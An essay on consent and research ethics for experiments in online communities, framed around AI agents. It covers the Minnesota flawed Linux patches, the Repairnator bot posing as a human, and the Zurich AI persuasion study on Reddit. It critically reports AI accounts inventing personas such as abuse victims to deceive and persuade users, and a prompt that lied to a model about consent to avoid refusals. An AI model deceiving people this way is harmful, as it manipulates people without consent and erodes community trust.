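# What past unconsented experiments on online communities teach about deploying AI agents in public

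## Consent, ethics review and experiments in public online spaces

Researchers can study an online community by reading what its members have already written, or by introducing material of their own and observing how members respond. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) is based only on reading 73,093 public posts about OpenClaw, a program through which an AI model acts on its user's behalf. A university ethics board found the work exempt because the researchers never interacted with the people who wrote the posts. In 2024, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments under invented identities on r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 1,700 comments in 404 threads. Nobody in either study had agreed to take part, but only the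 Zurich team changed the conversation it was measuring.

A field experiment changes something in a real setting and measures how people there respond. Such experiments are easy to run online because anyone with an account can usually enter the setting. Researchers and companies have repeatedly run them on forums, social networks and open-source software projects without asking the people affected, who have answered with bans, legal threats and new rules. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents began to reach strangers in similar ways, either because someone sent them or by accident during a test.

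Even research that only reads public posts raises ethical questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* mentions the old comparison with a public park, where a researcher may sit and watch, but adds that public and private are much harder to separate online. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of public Reddit posts, had a review board's approval and still paraphrased every example, on the grounds that people who post in public keep some expectation of privacy. An experiment raises the further question of what researchers may do to people, beyond how they may use what people have already written.

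### Consent and what can stand in for it

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives beforehand, knowing what the researchers will do and free to refuse. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, lists what researchers must tell the person. In the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the list includes the fact that this is research, its purpose and duration, the procedures, the foreseeable risks and benefits, and whom to contact with questions. Researchers must also tell the person that they can refuse or stop partway through without penalty.

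Many field experiments would fail if everyone knew about them, so researchers use deception. They mislead people about a study's nature or purpose, or hide that there is a study at all. Online, they usually do this with sock-puppet accounts, which pose as someone else to hide who runs them. The usual remedy is debriefing, in which researchers tell people after the study that they were in it and what was done to them. Sen and colleagues note that debriefing has practical limits in large or anonymous online studies. Someone who read a thread without replying, or who has since deleted their account, will probably never learn that they were in a study.

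Gatekeeper permission is agreement from the people who run a community. On a forum or wiki, these are the moderators, who enforce the rules. In an open-source project, they are the maintainers, who decide which proposed code changes (called patches or pull requests) enter the software. Both are often volunteers. A moderator who agrees to an experiment has not consented on behalf of each member, but does know the local rules and can watch for problems and stop the experiment if needed. In open-source projects, asking for permission may spoil the results, because the maintainers may be the people whose behavior the researcher wants to measure.

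### The Belmont principles

The Belmont Report (1979) sets out the three ethical principles on which the US rules are based. A national commission created by the National Research Act of 1974 wrote it with abuses such as the Tuskegee study in mind. That study withheld effective treatment from poor Black men to observe the course of untreated syphilis.

Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. The requirement of informed consent comes mainly from this principle. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing likely benefits and minimizing likely harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commissioners warned especially against choosing a group because it is easy to reach or manipulate. They were thinking of prisoners and ward patients, but software developers on an open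 mailing list are also very easy to reach.

The report allows researchers to withhold some information from participants on three conditions: withholding it is truly necessary to the study's goals, no undisclosed risk is more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing participants where appropriate. Researchers must also answer direct questions about the research truthfully. Denying the experiment from a sock-puppet account when a forum member asks about it would break this rule, even if the experiment were harmless. The report also distinguishes studies that disclosure would ruin from studies where it would only inconvenience the researcher.

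In a footnote, the Belmont Report declines to set policy on "social experimentation" because its problems may differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research. It leaves the question to a successor to the commission that wrote the report.

### Who counts as a human subject, and when a board may waive consent

An ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that judges research on people before it starts. An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Whether a study goes to the board depends largely on whether it has human subjects.

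Under the Common Rule, a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and then uses or studies it, or if the researcher obtains or uses private information that identifies them. Intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, and interaction includes any communication between researcher and subject.

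If a researcher posts a comment under a false name and studies the replies, the people who reply are human subjects, because the researcher has communicated with them and is analysing the result. People who only read the thread probably are not, since the researcher learns nothing about them, even though the comment may have changed their minds too. Because the definition of a human subject covers only people "about whom" a researcher obtains information, a researcher who maintains that a study concerns a procedure or a piece of software, and not the people who operate it, can argue that it involves no human subjects.

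Research that only reads public posts seldom needs full review. The rule exempts the observation of public behaviour under certain conditions, for instance that the researcher records it without identifying anyone. It also exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. Brief, harmless behavioural interventions are exempt too, but only with adults who have agreed beforehand to take part and, if the researcher deceives them, to be deceived. A covert experiment on a forum doesn't qualify for this exemption because its subjects haven't agreed to take part.

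What such an experiment needs is a waiver of consent, a board's permission to study people without asking them. The conditions stand in section 46.116(f) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The board must find, and document, that:

1. the study exposes its subjects to minimal risk at most;
2. the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. if they use private information that identifies people, they could not practicably use it in a form that does not;
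4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

Research poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort that the researchers anticipate is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The judgment depends heavily on whose daily life the review board considers. A board could reason that one more bot adds little harm to a forum already full of bots and insults, but a moderator who spends each evening removing bots might consider another one to be exactly the kind of harm that matters.

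All five conditions concern the subjects, and none covers the community's own rules, its moderators' agreement, or the burden on people who are not subjects. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the Zurich team's comments, makes the related criticism that a framework built on individual consent can miss collective norms and harm to the community as a whole. It suggests that future guidelines may need to include consultation with communities, disclosure of AI authorship, and a ban on impersonation in places meant for deliberation.

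Official bodies have long known that the rules fit the internet badly. A federal advisory committee acknowledged in SACHRP's *Considerations and Recommendations Concerning Internet Research and Human Subjects Research Regulations* (2013) that regulations written some thirty years earlier did not address many issues in internet research. OHRP, the office that oversees the rules, stated in slides the next year (2014) that it had no formal written guidance specifically on internet research. The next revision may loosen the rules, since HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists wider exemptions for certain low-risk research among the changes under consideration. HHS had not yet published its proposal when Gill wrote about it in September 2026 in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*.

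### What the Menlo Report added for computing

Computer security researchers ran into these gaps early. They probe networks, run captured malware and look for flaws in systems that millions of people use, often without dealing directly with any of them. Finn and Shilton (2023), in *Ethics governance development*, describe how a group of computer scientists, government funders and lawyers wrote guidelines based on past controversies in the field. Those guidelines, published as *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), keep the three Belmont principles and add a fourth, Respect for Law and Public Interest. Under this principle, researchers should find out which laws, contracts and terms of use apply to their work, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. Even with a review board's waiver, a researcher may still break a privacy or trespass statute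 that requires the consent of a system's owner.

The larger change in *The Menlo Report* is its recommendation that researchers ask whether their work could harm humans, rather than whether it has human subjects, as a board does under the Common Rule. It extends respect for persons to individuals who "are not targets of research yet are impacted". For example, a researcher might run live malware on a laboratory machine to watch how criminals control it. The research is about the malware, but if the malware escapes, it harms strangers whose computers it infects, and a consent procedure aimed at subjects would not have reached them.

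The guidelines start with a list of everyone with a stake in the study: users, network owners, the wider society and criminals who might exploit the findings. They ask researchers to prepare for accidents, for example by listing whom to notify, and to alert a service provider when contacting each person is impractical. Sen and colleagues use the term "social challenge studies" for online research that exposes people or systems to something harmful. Their examples include flawed patches that University of Minnesota researchers sent to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They compare these studies to medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers and researchers have to keep the pathogen from spreading to anyone else.

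*The Menlo Report* accepts that the owner of a network or platform may sometimes consent on behalf of its customers when it is impractical for researchers to ask each of them. It also holds that one member's consent does not imply consent from the rest of a group. The owners it describes are typically businesses that have contracts with their customers. Volunteer moderators have no such contract with a forum's members, and it is unclear whether they could consent on members' behalf in the same way.

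The guidelines recommend no means of enforcement. EPIC (2012), a US privacy organisation, objected to this when the Department of Homeland Security invited comments. It urged the department to follow the federal privacy laws instead of adopting unenforceable principles that gave individuals few rights.

### Whom the rules bind

The Common Rule applies to research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. In practice it mostly covers universities, hospitals and other institutions that receive public money. Many universities hold their privately funded work to similar standards. Other countries have their own arrangements, and Sen and colleagues note that review boards are far more common in North America than elsewhere.

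Most companies and private persons fall outside the jurisdiction of ethics boards. Facebook, which once altered the emotional tone of some users' news feeds to see how they would react, needed no federal permission to experiment on its own service with its own money. Two recent studies of AI agents were also outside any board's jurisdiction. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of agents in group chats, was conducted under a private company and followed the guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers instead. Participants had agreed to take part, but that agreement did not cover the later analysis of their messages, so the team asked for consent again. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), independent researchers collected public records from an online marketplace and limited their own intervention to one application for a trivial task. Both teams seem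 to have been careful, but no board would have reviewed the work of a less careful team either.

A second gap arises because the Common Rule defines research by its purpose, as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A firm that tests a product on strangers only to improve the product may not be doing research under this definition, even if the strangers experience exactly what they would have in a study.

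### Agents, operators and uninvolved people

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by itself through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code platform. The operator is the person or organisation that starts it and chooses its goal and tools. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset from a social network where agents post and people may only watch, relies on this distinction between agent and operator. The agents are not human subjects, but the people who deployed them may never have agreed to let anyone archive what the agents wrote.

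An uninvolved person is someone who is affected by an experiment or an agent but does not operate or use it and did not agree to take part. A maintainer who spends an hour reviewing an agent's pull request is one, and so is a stranger who answers an agent's email believing a human wrote it. If the operator is a university researcher studying the stranger's replies, the stranger is a human subject and the agent is the means of contact. If the operator is a hobbyist who wanted a chore done, the stranger loses just as much time, but there is no investigator, human subject or review board. *The Menlo Report* comes closest to covering both cases, since its test is possible harm to humans, but it too is guidance for research.

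### Approval, contact, discovery, sanction, repair

Cases like these tend to go through five stages: approval, contact, discovery, sanction and repair. At approval, a review board, a manager or an operator acting alone decides that the intervention may go ahead. At contact, it reaches people and begins to take up their time, damage their trust or do worse harm. At discovery, those people learn what happened from a debriefing, a published paper or their own investigation. At sanction, they or others respond, for example by banning an account, threatening a lawsuit or pressing for a paper to be withdrawn. Repair covers the clean-up, the apologies and any change of rules.

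Ethics boards do most of their review when deciding whether to approve a study, without the people affected present. A board can later suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm, but only if it learns of the problem. Moderators and maintainers usually get involved after someone discovers the experiment, when it has already reached their community. They can remove posts, reject code and close accounts, whether or not the person responsible answers to an ethics board.

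## Flawed patches sent to the Linux kernel

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux maintainers would notice a harmful change disguised as a helpful one. They sent a handful of patches, each a few lines long, and none of the flawed ones became part of Linux. By the following May, a leading kernel developer had banned the whole university, and about eighty others had helped recheck 435 of its past contributions. Most of the affair took place on public mailing lists, so we can distinguish the experiment's direct effects on people from their reactions after they learned of it.

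### How a patch gets into the kernel

The Linux kernel runs on billions of devices, including Android phones. Wu and Lu's *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* reports that it has more than 28 million lines of code from over 22,000 contributors. Anyone may propose a change by emailing a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, to the few maintainers responsible for that part of the code, with a copy to a public mailing list. The maintainers read the patch, may run tools on it, and reply with questions, objections or approval. If a maintainer is satisfied, they apply the patch and it becomes a commit, an entry in the project's permanent history. The commit then passes up to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and keeps the main version. Greg Kroah-Hartman maintains the stable versions, which many distributors build on.

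Although the list is public, usually only the key maintainers answer a given patch, and they review mostly by hand. A maintainer can see fairly quickly whether five new lines do what their author says. Working out how those lines might affect the rest of the kernel takes much longer, so maintainers rely on the author to have found a real problem, tested the fix and described it honestly. When Wu and Lu reported their findings to kernel developers before submitting the paper, the developers replied that their community was built on trust. They wanted to treat everyone equally and would not assume that some contributors were malicious. They also admitted that reviewers make mistakes. This trust saves reviewers a great deal of work because they don't have to search every patch for something hidden.

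### The "hypocrite commits" study

Wu and Lu wanted to know whether an attacker could exploit that trust with what they called "hypocrite commits", small patches that fix something minor while opening a serious security hole. The question was reasonable. A reader commenting on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the kernel news site LWN, pointed out that a real attacker would not publish a paper afterwards, and that most likely nobody would ever spot the patches.

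Most of the study required no deception. Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, describe collecting 138 earlier patches that had introduced vulnerabilities by accident and analysing why reviewers had missed them. Only the final demonstration involved maintainers who didn't know about it. By the researchers' account, it went as follows:

1. They found three minor bugs in the kernel that a careless fix would turn into something worse.
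2. For each bug they wrote a flawed fix of fewer than five lines, and a correct one to keep in reserve.
3. They emailed the flawed fixes to the maintainers from accounts that did not show who they were.
4. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied the correct version.

The safeguard relied on the time between a maintainer approving a patch by email and the patch being committed. Wu and Lu say that the maintainers confirmed in all three cases that they would not go ahead with the patch, and that a later check of different versions of Linux found none of the flawed patches. This precaution protected Linux users but not the maintainers, whose time the experiment used up whether or not a patch went in. The researchers acknowledged this and apologised. They had kept the patches short and chosen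 real bugs so that the maintainers would at least end up with three fixes.

They did not ask anyone in charge of the kernel for permission. They later explained in an open letter, quoted by Das (2021) in *The Linux Kernel Team May Not Be Entirely Happy*, that maintainers who knew of the study would have been on the lookout for the patches. They also did not apply to the university's review board beforehand, because they did not regard the study as research on people. The board exempted it only afterwards.

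Wu and Lu concluded that a malicious contributor could feasibly introduce vulnerabilities into open-source software because anyone can submit patches, maintainers have too little time, and the code is too complex to check fully by hand. They recommended better automatic testing and more people reviewing each patch. They also recommended that each project's code of conduct have contributors promise "to not intend to introduce bugs", a rule their own experiment would have broken.

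The demonstration supports this conclusion less well than the paper implies. A list that Kees Cook (2021) defended on the kernel mailing list has five patches, sent from two accounts between 4 and 21 August 2020. Cook was a member of the Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers that advises the Linux Foundation. LWN reviewed the researchers' own summary in an article that destinyland excerpts in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One of the five patches was an ordinary bug fix accidentally sent from the wrong account. In another, the intended bug did not work, so the patch was valid. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had noticed the bug. The university counts only four patches, from 9 August onwards, presumably because it leaves out the one sent by mistake.

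The researchers and one reviewer disagree about whether a planted bug was really a bug. In *Looking back at the UMN episode*, a reviewer who posts as error27 (2021) recalls finding other bugs in one of the patches, then hearing from the researchers that the planted one had been missed. The reviewer told them it was not a bug, because another part of the code kept the memory in use, but the researchers stood by their view. Three flawed patches would be too few to estimate how often reviewers miss such bugs, even if maintainers had merged all of them. The 138 historical patches are better evidence that subtle flaws get through, and Wu and Lu could study those without deceiving anyone.

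### Objections in November, a ban in April

Nobody had caught the researchers before Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, after the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major security conference, had accepted it. Other researchers objected. On 1 December, Sarah Jamie Lewis and others (2020), in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, wrote to the conference's chairs that the study appeared to have experimented on human subjects, namely open-source developers. Wu and Lu published their answers to the criticism two weeks later, and the paper stayed on the programme. They had removed identifying details from the three cases it described, so other kernel developers could not tell which patches had been part of the study.

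On 6 April 2021, another developer at the university sent the kernel five patches based on the output of an experimental static-analysis tool, which looks for bugs in code without running it. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes these patches as part of a later project, sent in good faith but superfluous and of poor quality. Edge (2021) reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that two developers questioned one of the patches. Kroah-Hartman concluded that the experiment on maintainers was still going on. He announced that he would ban all future contributions from the university, and posted 190 patches to undo as many of its earlier changes as he could find.

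Kroah-Hartman was wrong about the April patches. On 22 April, Cook wrote for the Technical Advisory Board that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to be in good faith. By then, according to LWN, the argument was already well under way. A week later, Kroah-Hartman was still posting reverts with a message that described commits from the university's addresses as sent in "bad faith". Pavel Machek (2021), a kernel developer, objected on the mailing list that there had been deception in 2020 but none in 2021. Cook agreed that the wording was "sub-optimal" and should have distinguished deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

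Kroah-Hartman's mistake is easy to understand. He knew that people at this university had sent flawed patches under false names, and he then saw a useless patch, apparently from the same circle, that made little sense as an honest fix. One commenter on LWN's article called his assumption of bad faith fair but pointed out that he did not yet know it to be true. Another argued that the April patches were so bad that nobody could have told them apart from deliberately flawed ones. Without the earlier deception, a maintainer would probably have simply rejected them with an irritated email.

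### The demands and the apology

Leaders of the University of Minnesota's computer science department wrote in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (21 April 2021) that they had learned the details of the research that day and had suspended it. Two days later the Linux Foundation sent the university a letter with three demands, which Tom's Hardware quotes in *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. The Foundation told the university to publicly identify every proposal of knowingly vulnerable code from any of its experiments, with dates, addresses and the software involved. It also wanted the researchers to withdraw all work for which they had apparently experimented on people without prior consent, and to receive no research credit for what was already online. Finally, it told the university to ensure that its ethics reviews would normally secure the consent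 of people in experiments.

The researchers replied to the community with an open letter on 24 April. They wrote that they had been wrong not to find a way to consult it, and that they had hurt it by making it a subject of research and wasting its effort. Corbet (2021), in *A letter from the UMN researchers*, quotes them apologising "unconditionally" for a breach of trust. Das thought the letter read more like an explanation than an apology, since much of it defended the study's aims. Kroah-Hartman answered that there was nothing more to discuss until the university had done what the Foundation asked. Machek thought this reply was needlessly harsh, and doubted that Kroah-Hartman could speak for all of Linux.

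The researchers disclosed the patches and withdrew the paper before its scheduled presentation in May. The Foundation met with the university on 6 May. The group apologised again the next day and called its project "inappropriately designed". Cook accepted the apology and thanked the group's members for their earlier bug fixes, writing that few researchers who study Linux bother to send patches at all. Machek had asked whether the kernel community owed the university an apology for the false accusation. Cook left that question to Kroah-Hartman and pointed out that the board had already tried to correct the record on 22 April.

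### What the re-review found and what it cost

Developers could not simply accept the 190 reverts, because undoing a correct fix would bring an old bug back. Each needed a review of its own. Ted Ts'o, who posts as tytso (2021) in *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, explained that Kroah-Hartman dropped a revert whenever reviewers found the original change valid, and otherwise kept it and added a proper fix where needed. The Technical Advisory Board widened the search to 435 commits and published the results on 5 May. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the breakdown:

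| Finding | Commits |
|---|---:|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

About 80% of the commits were correct. Mistakes were found in 64 commits, or about 15%, including those already repaired. That rate may not be unusually high, since the board gave no comparable rate for other contributors, and Wu and Lu's own data show that honest patches often introduce bugs. The re-review found no further deliberate flaws. Slashdot's *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches* reports that Kroah-Hartman sent the resulting reverts and repairs for Linux 5.13 later in May.

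Nobody seems to have recorded how long the re-review took. At 20 minutes per commit, re-reviewing 435 commits would have taken 145 hours. That is more than three and a half working weeks for one person, or about an hour and 40 minutes for each of the 85 reviewers the board thanked. At ten minutes per commit the total would be about 73 hours, and at an hour it would be 435. These estimates exclude time spent writing the fixes, compiling the board's report and arguing about the affair.

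The experiment itself must have taken up far less of maintainers' time. Even if they spent an hour on each of the five patches from August 2020, that would be five of the 145 hours, or about a thirtieth. Nearly all the work arose because people no longer knew which of the university's patches they could trust.

It is less clear who should answer for those extra hours. In the discussion under LWN's article, one reader blamed Kroah-Hartman for giving other maintainers so many patches to review without consulting anyone, and thought maintainers should take such suspicions to the board first. Another replied that a project's first duty is to its users, and that a maintainer who sees signs of foul play should undo everything suspicious at once and investigate afterwards. Both have a point, but the researchers could have prevented most of the trouble. They had used anonymous accounts and redacted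 the patches in the paper, partly to spare the maintainers embarrassment. If they had also given the board a full list of the patches in 2020, Kroah-Hartman would have had far less reason to suspect the rest.

### Rules for the next researchers

The board wanted the university to find an experienced developer who would check patches before anyone sent them to the kernel, explain the community's expectations, and stop questionable research before it began. Until the university had such a process, Cook wrote, its patches would "continue to find a chilly reception". The board offered to help set one up, as it had for other groups.

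It also promised a written guide for researchers, which was in the kernel's documentation by version 6.1. The guide, *Researcher Guidelines*, permits anyone to study the code, the public mailing lists and the project's history. Research on developers' behaviour requires the explicit agreement of each developer involved, after full disclosure. The guidelines also settle an ambiguity that the Minnesota study had exploited. Sending a patch counts as interacting with developers, who "have already consented to receiving good faith contributions", but this consent does not extend to deliberately flawed patches or misleading information. The guidelines list the harms these can cause, including lost time and morale for developers, risk to users, and loss of trust in the contributor's whole organisation.

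On a strict reading of the guidelines, permission from a gatekeeper such as Torvalds would not be enough for a secret test of the review process, because the individual reviewers would not have agreed to it. That reading rules out what Wu and Lu considered the only realistic way to run their experiment.

Much of the rest of the document deals more with sloppy patches than with deceptive ones. A researcher who sends a patch should describe the problem, how it could arise on a running system, which tools found it, how the fix was tested and who else has reviewed it. In the guidelines' sample patch, the author names the imaginary analysis tool that found the problem and admits to having no device to test the fix on. First-time contributors should have someone vet their patches privately, and must do so if kernel developers have told them that their work needs closer review. The kernel has separate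 rules for code written with AI.

Corbet and Williams (2023) proposed a section discouraging surveys, and the current kernel guidelines contain one. Developers can refuse or ignore a survey, but they already receive too much email and gain nothing from answering. The Linux kernel documentation suggests that researchers explain their projects at developer events. This guidance goes beyond what an ethics board would normally require by trying to keep even openly conducted research from wasting developers' attention.

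### Was it right to ban a whole university?

The ban applied to everyone at the university, including people who had never heard of the study. A reader posting as nspattak (2021), commenting on LWN's article *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, accepted that this was unfair to individuals but thought it justified, because a university that takes credit for its research must also take the blame. A more practical argument is that kernel developers have no authority over a professor or an ethics board, but they can refuse patches, and refusing them from a whole institution gets the attention of people who do have that authority. Another commenter remarked that banning a university is more likely to make the news than banning one person.

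The timing suggests that the ban prompted the university and the researchers to act. The December letter to the conference chairs had led to some published clarifications but no withdrawal. Within three weeks of the ban, the department had suspended the research, the researchers had apologised and withdrawn the paper, and the university had confirmed the board's findings. The publicity and the Linux Foundation's letter, which made specific demands, may also have contributed. The foundation's letter might have achieved the same without a ban.

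The ban was a poor way to keep bad patches out, because the flawed patches had come from Gmail accounts and anyone planning to send more could have opened another. It also stopped honest work. Wu and Lu's group had, by its own count, found and fixed more than a thousand kernel bugs, and the board reviewed the university's commits and found most of them correct.

The ban is easiest to defend as an emergency measure. For a day or two, Kroah-Hartman had reason to believe that someone was sending harmful code, and he had no quick way to tell which patches were safe. That justification was much weaker after the board's statement of 22 April, and from then on the ban was mostly punishment, some of it for an offence that had not happened. The board's own conditions were better targeted. Having the research group arrange for an experienced reviewer addresses the cause of the trouble directly, without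 punishing members of the university who had nothing to do with the study. It is hard to say whether the affair has deterred other researchers, because nobody can count the experiments that people decided against.

According to a comment by ghane (2021) on *Looking back at the UMN episode*, Kroah-Hartman later said that he gets to be mad once a year and that this had been the time. Torvalds was calmer. In remarks that tytso quotes, he doubted that the episode had been a huge deal technically, but called it a breach of trust.

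### Repairnator, a bot with a human name

In 2017 and 2018, another group of researchers also sent patches to open-source projects under a false identity, and hardly anyone seems to have minded. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot that watched public Java projects for versions that failed their automatic tests. The bot tried to reproduce each failure and then searched for a code change that would make the tests pass. The researchers proposed these changes under the name Luc Esape, presented as a junior developer, because they expected people to judge a bot's work more harshly. Developers accepted five of the patches in 2018, and the researchers then disclosed on the pull requests that Luc was a bot.

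This study also deceived developers who had not agreed to take part. In one respect it was more plainly an experiment on people than the Minnesota study, because the researchers wanted to know whether human developers would accept the bot's work. But the patches were meant to help. Each addressed a failure the project already had, and a developer who learned the truth afterwards still had a working fix and no reason to recheck anything. The researchers did not publish a paper about how easily they had fooled the reviewers, and they revealed the deception where the people concerned would see it.

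Comparing Repairnator with the Minnesota patches of April 2021 suggests that maintainers care less about who wrote a patch than about whether it wastes their time or endangers their project. The April patches were honest but useless, and they led to a ban. Repairnator submitted its patches as Luc Esape, a person who did not exist, and developers merged them. The comparison is loose, because the projects were different and the kernel's developers had been deceived before. Repairnator was also tiny, and it may have caused little anger partly because few people heard of it.

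A false name can do harm even when the code is good. Maintainers often give newcomers extra help, hoping they will stay, and one reviewer in the Minnesota case had tried to mentor the person behind a sock-puppet account. Anyone who had encouraged Luc Esape, a bot with an invented name, would have wasted the effort too. The name also made it unclear who would be responsible for the code. The developers of Eclipse Ditto, which received a patch, replied that they could only accept contributions from people who had signed the Eclipse Foundation's contributor agreement, which a bot could not do.

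## AI-written comments in a Reddit debate forum

On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue them out of it. The forum has nearly four million members. Its extensive rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the posted view, require members to stay civil, and ban undisclosed AI-written comments. When a reply makes the original poster reconsider, they award it a delta (∆). From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich counted deltas to find out how persuasive AI is when people don't know they are arguing with it.

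The r/changemyview forum was well suited to studying AI persuasion. Its users ask to be persuaded for reasons of their own, and they publicly record when someone succeeds. Many earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew that researchers were watching.

Still, a delta can mean several things. *Change My View?* (2026), an analysis of 3,051 older posts from the forum, distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who modify it and those who only concede a good point. In the Zurich team's own example, one of the milder cases, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers in scarce subjects thanked a critic for raising factors the poster had ignored, and awarded a delta without saying that they had given up the idea.

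### How the study worked

The unsigned draft *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the team's method. An AI model first excluded new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The team then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the system, balancing the versions by topic and reading difficulty. The generic version received only the post's title and text. The personalised version also received guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The "community aligned" version was a model that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

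For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it went up to keep out anything harmful or unethical, but evidently did not screen out comments written as invented people.

To guess a poster's traits, a separate model read their last 100 posts and comments. The prompt, which appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, included instructions to look for clues such as regional slang, a first job or the forums someone visits. It also included the claim that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although they had done neither. This was presumably meant to stop the model from refusing. The Week's *Secret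 AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals, who found it ironic that the researchers had needed to lie to a language model as well.

### What the deltas show about persuasion

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. More than half of these posts later disappeared, and the team analysed only the remaining 478.

| Comments by | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
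|---|---:|---:|
| Generic version | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised version | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned version | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The personalised version would have ranked above 99% of members who had written at least 30 comments in a year.

The team assigned posts at random, so the three AI versions can be compared fairly. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* calls the personalised version the most persuasive, but its lead was tiny. If the three groups were about equal in size, personalised comments earned roughly 29 deltas and generic ones 27. Searching people's posting histories was the most intrusive part of the study, and it made no detectable difference, though a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed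 in samples this small. The version trained on winning comments did about half as well as the generic one, though even those two intervals overlap slightly.

The comparison with human members is much less reliable, because nobody assigned posts to them at random. The AI avoided posts about recent events and submitted only the best of 16 attempts, while the human figure covers whatever members chose to write. The researchers do not say whether they also left deleted posts out of the human figure, which could matter a good deal. By The Decoder's count, the accounts posted 1,783 comments in all and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. That is roughly half the average rate in the 478 posts the researchers analysed, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The researchers did check that the AI's advantage was not due to its quick replies, and they found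 similar results across topics.

In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a prompt from the study's planning documents that prohibits the AI from lying about facts but includes the line "you are allowed to make up a persona". He points out that the study may therefore have compared debaters who make up personal stories with debaters who stick to the truth, rather than AI with humans. Some human members surely embellish too, but nobody knows how many. Testing a version of the AI without invented personas would have helped show whether the personas affected the results, but the team did not include one.

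The general finding is still plausible. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that it agrees with laboratory experiments, which also found AI more persuasive than most people (*‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’*, 2025). The Zurich study adds evidence that AI-written comments, helped by invented life stories, can win deltas from people who think they are talking to a person. It can't show whether anyone still held the new view a week later or acted on it. It also can't rule out that some posters were using AI themselves.

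The researchers also claimed that no member had ever voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments, which they took as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit had shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 original accounts within two weeks. Those accounts could still view the forum, but nobody else saw their posts. The researchers gave these figures after the affair became public, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). In their draft, they reported only that nobody had voiced suspicion.

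Members may also have kept their suspicions to themselves. When the moderators announced the affair in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they reassured members that discussing the fake accounts would not break the forum's Rule 3, so calling someone a bot in an ordinary thread is presumably against the rules. Logan MacGregor, a member who later became a moderator, told Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, that he had identified one of the accounts as a bot. He first took it for part of a foreign disinformation campaign, and he never reported it.

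### The invented identities

Many of the accounts claimed personal experience of the topic under discussion. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a comment by an account posing as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15. Another account wrote "as a Black man" and accused Black people of playing a victim game, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In a thread about banning paid surrogacy, The Decoder found an account claiming to have been a surrogate mother. The moderators' list includes accounts posing as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

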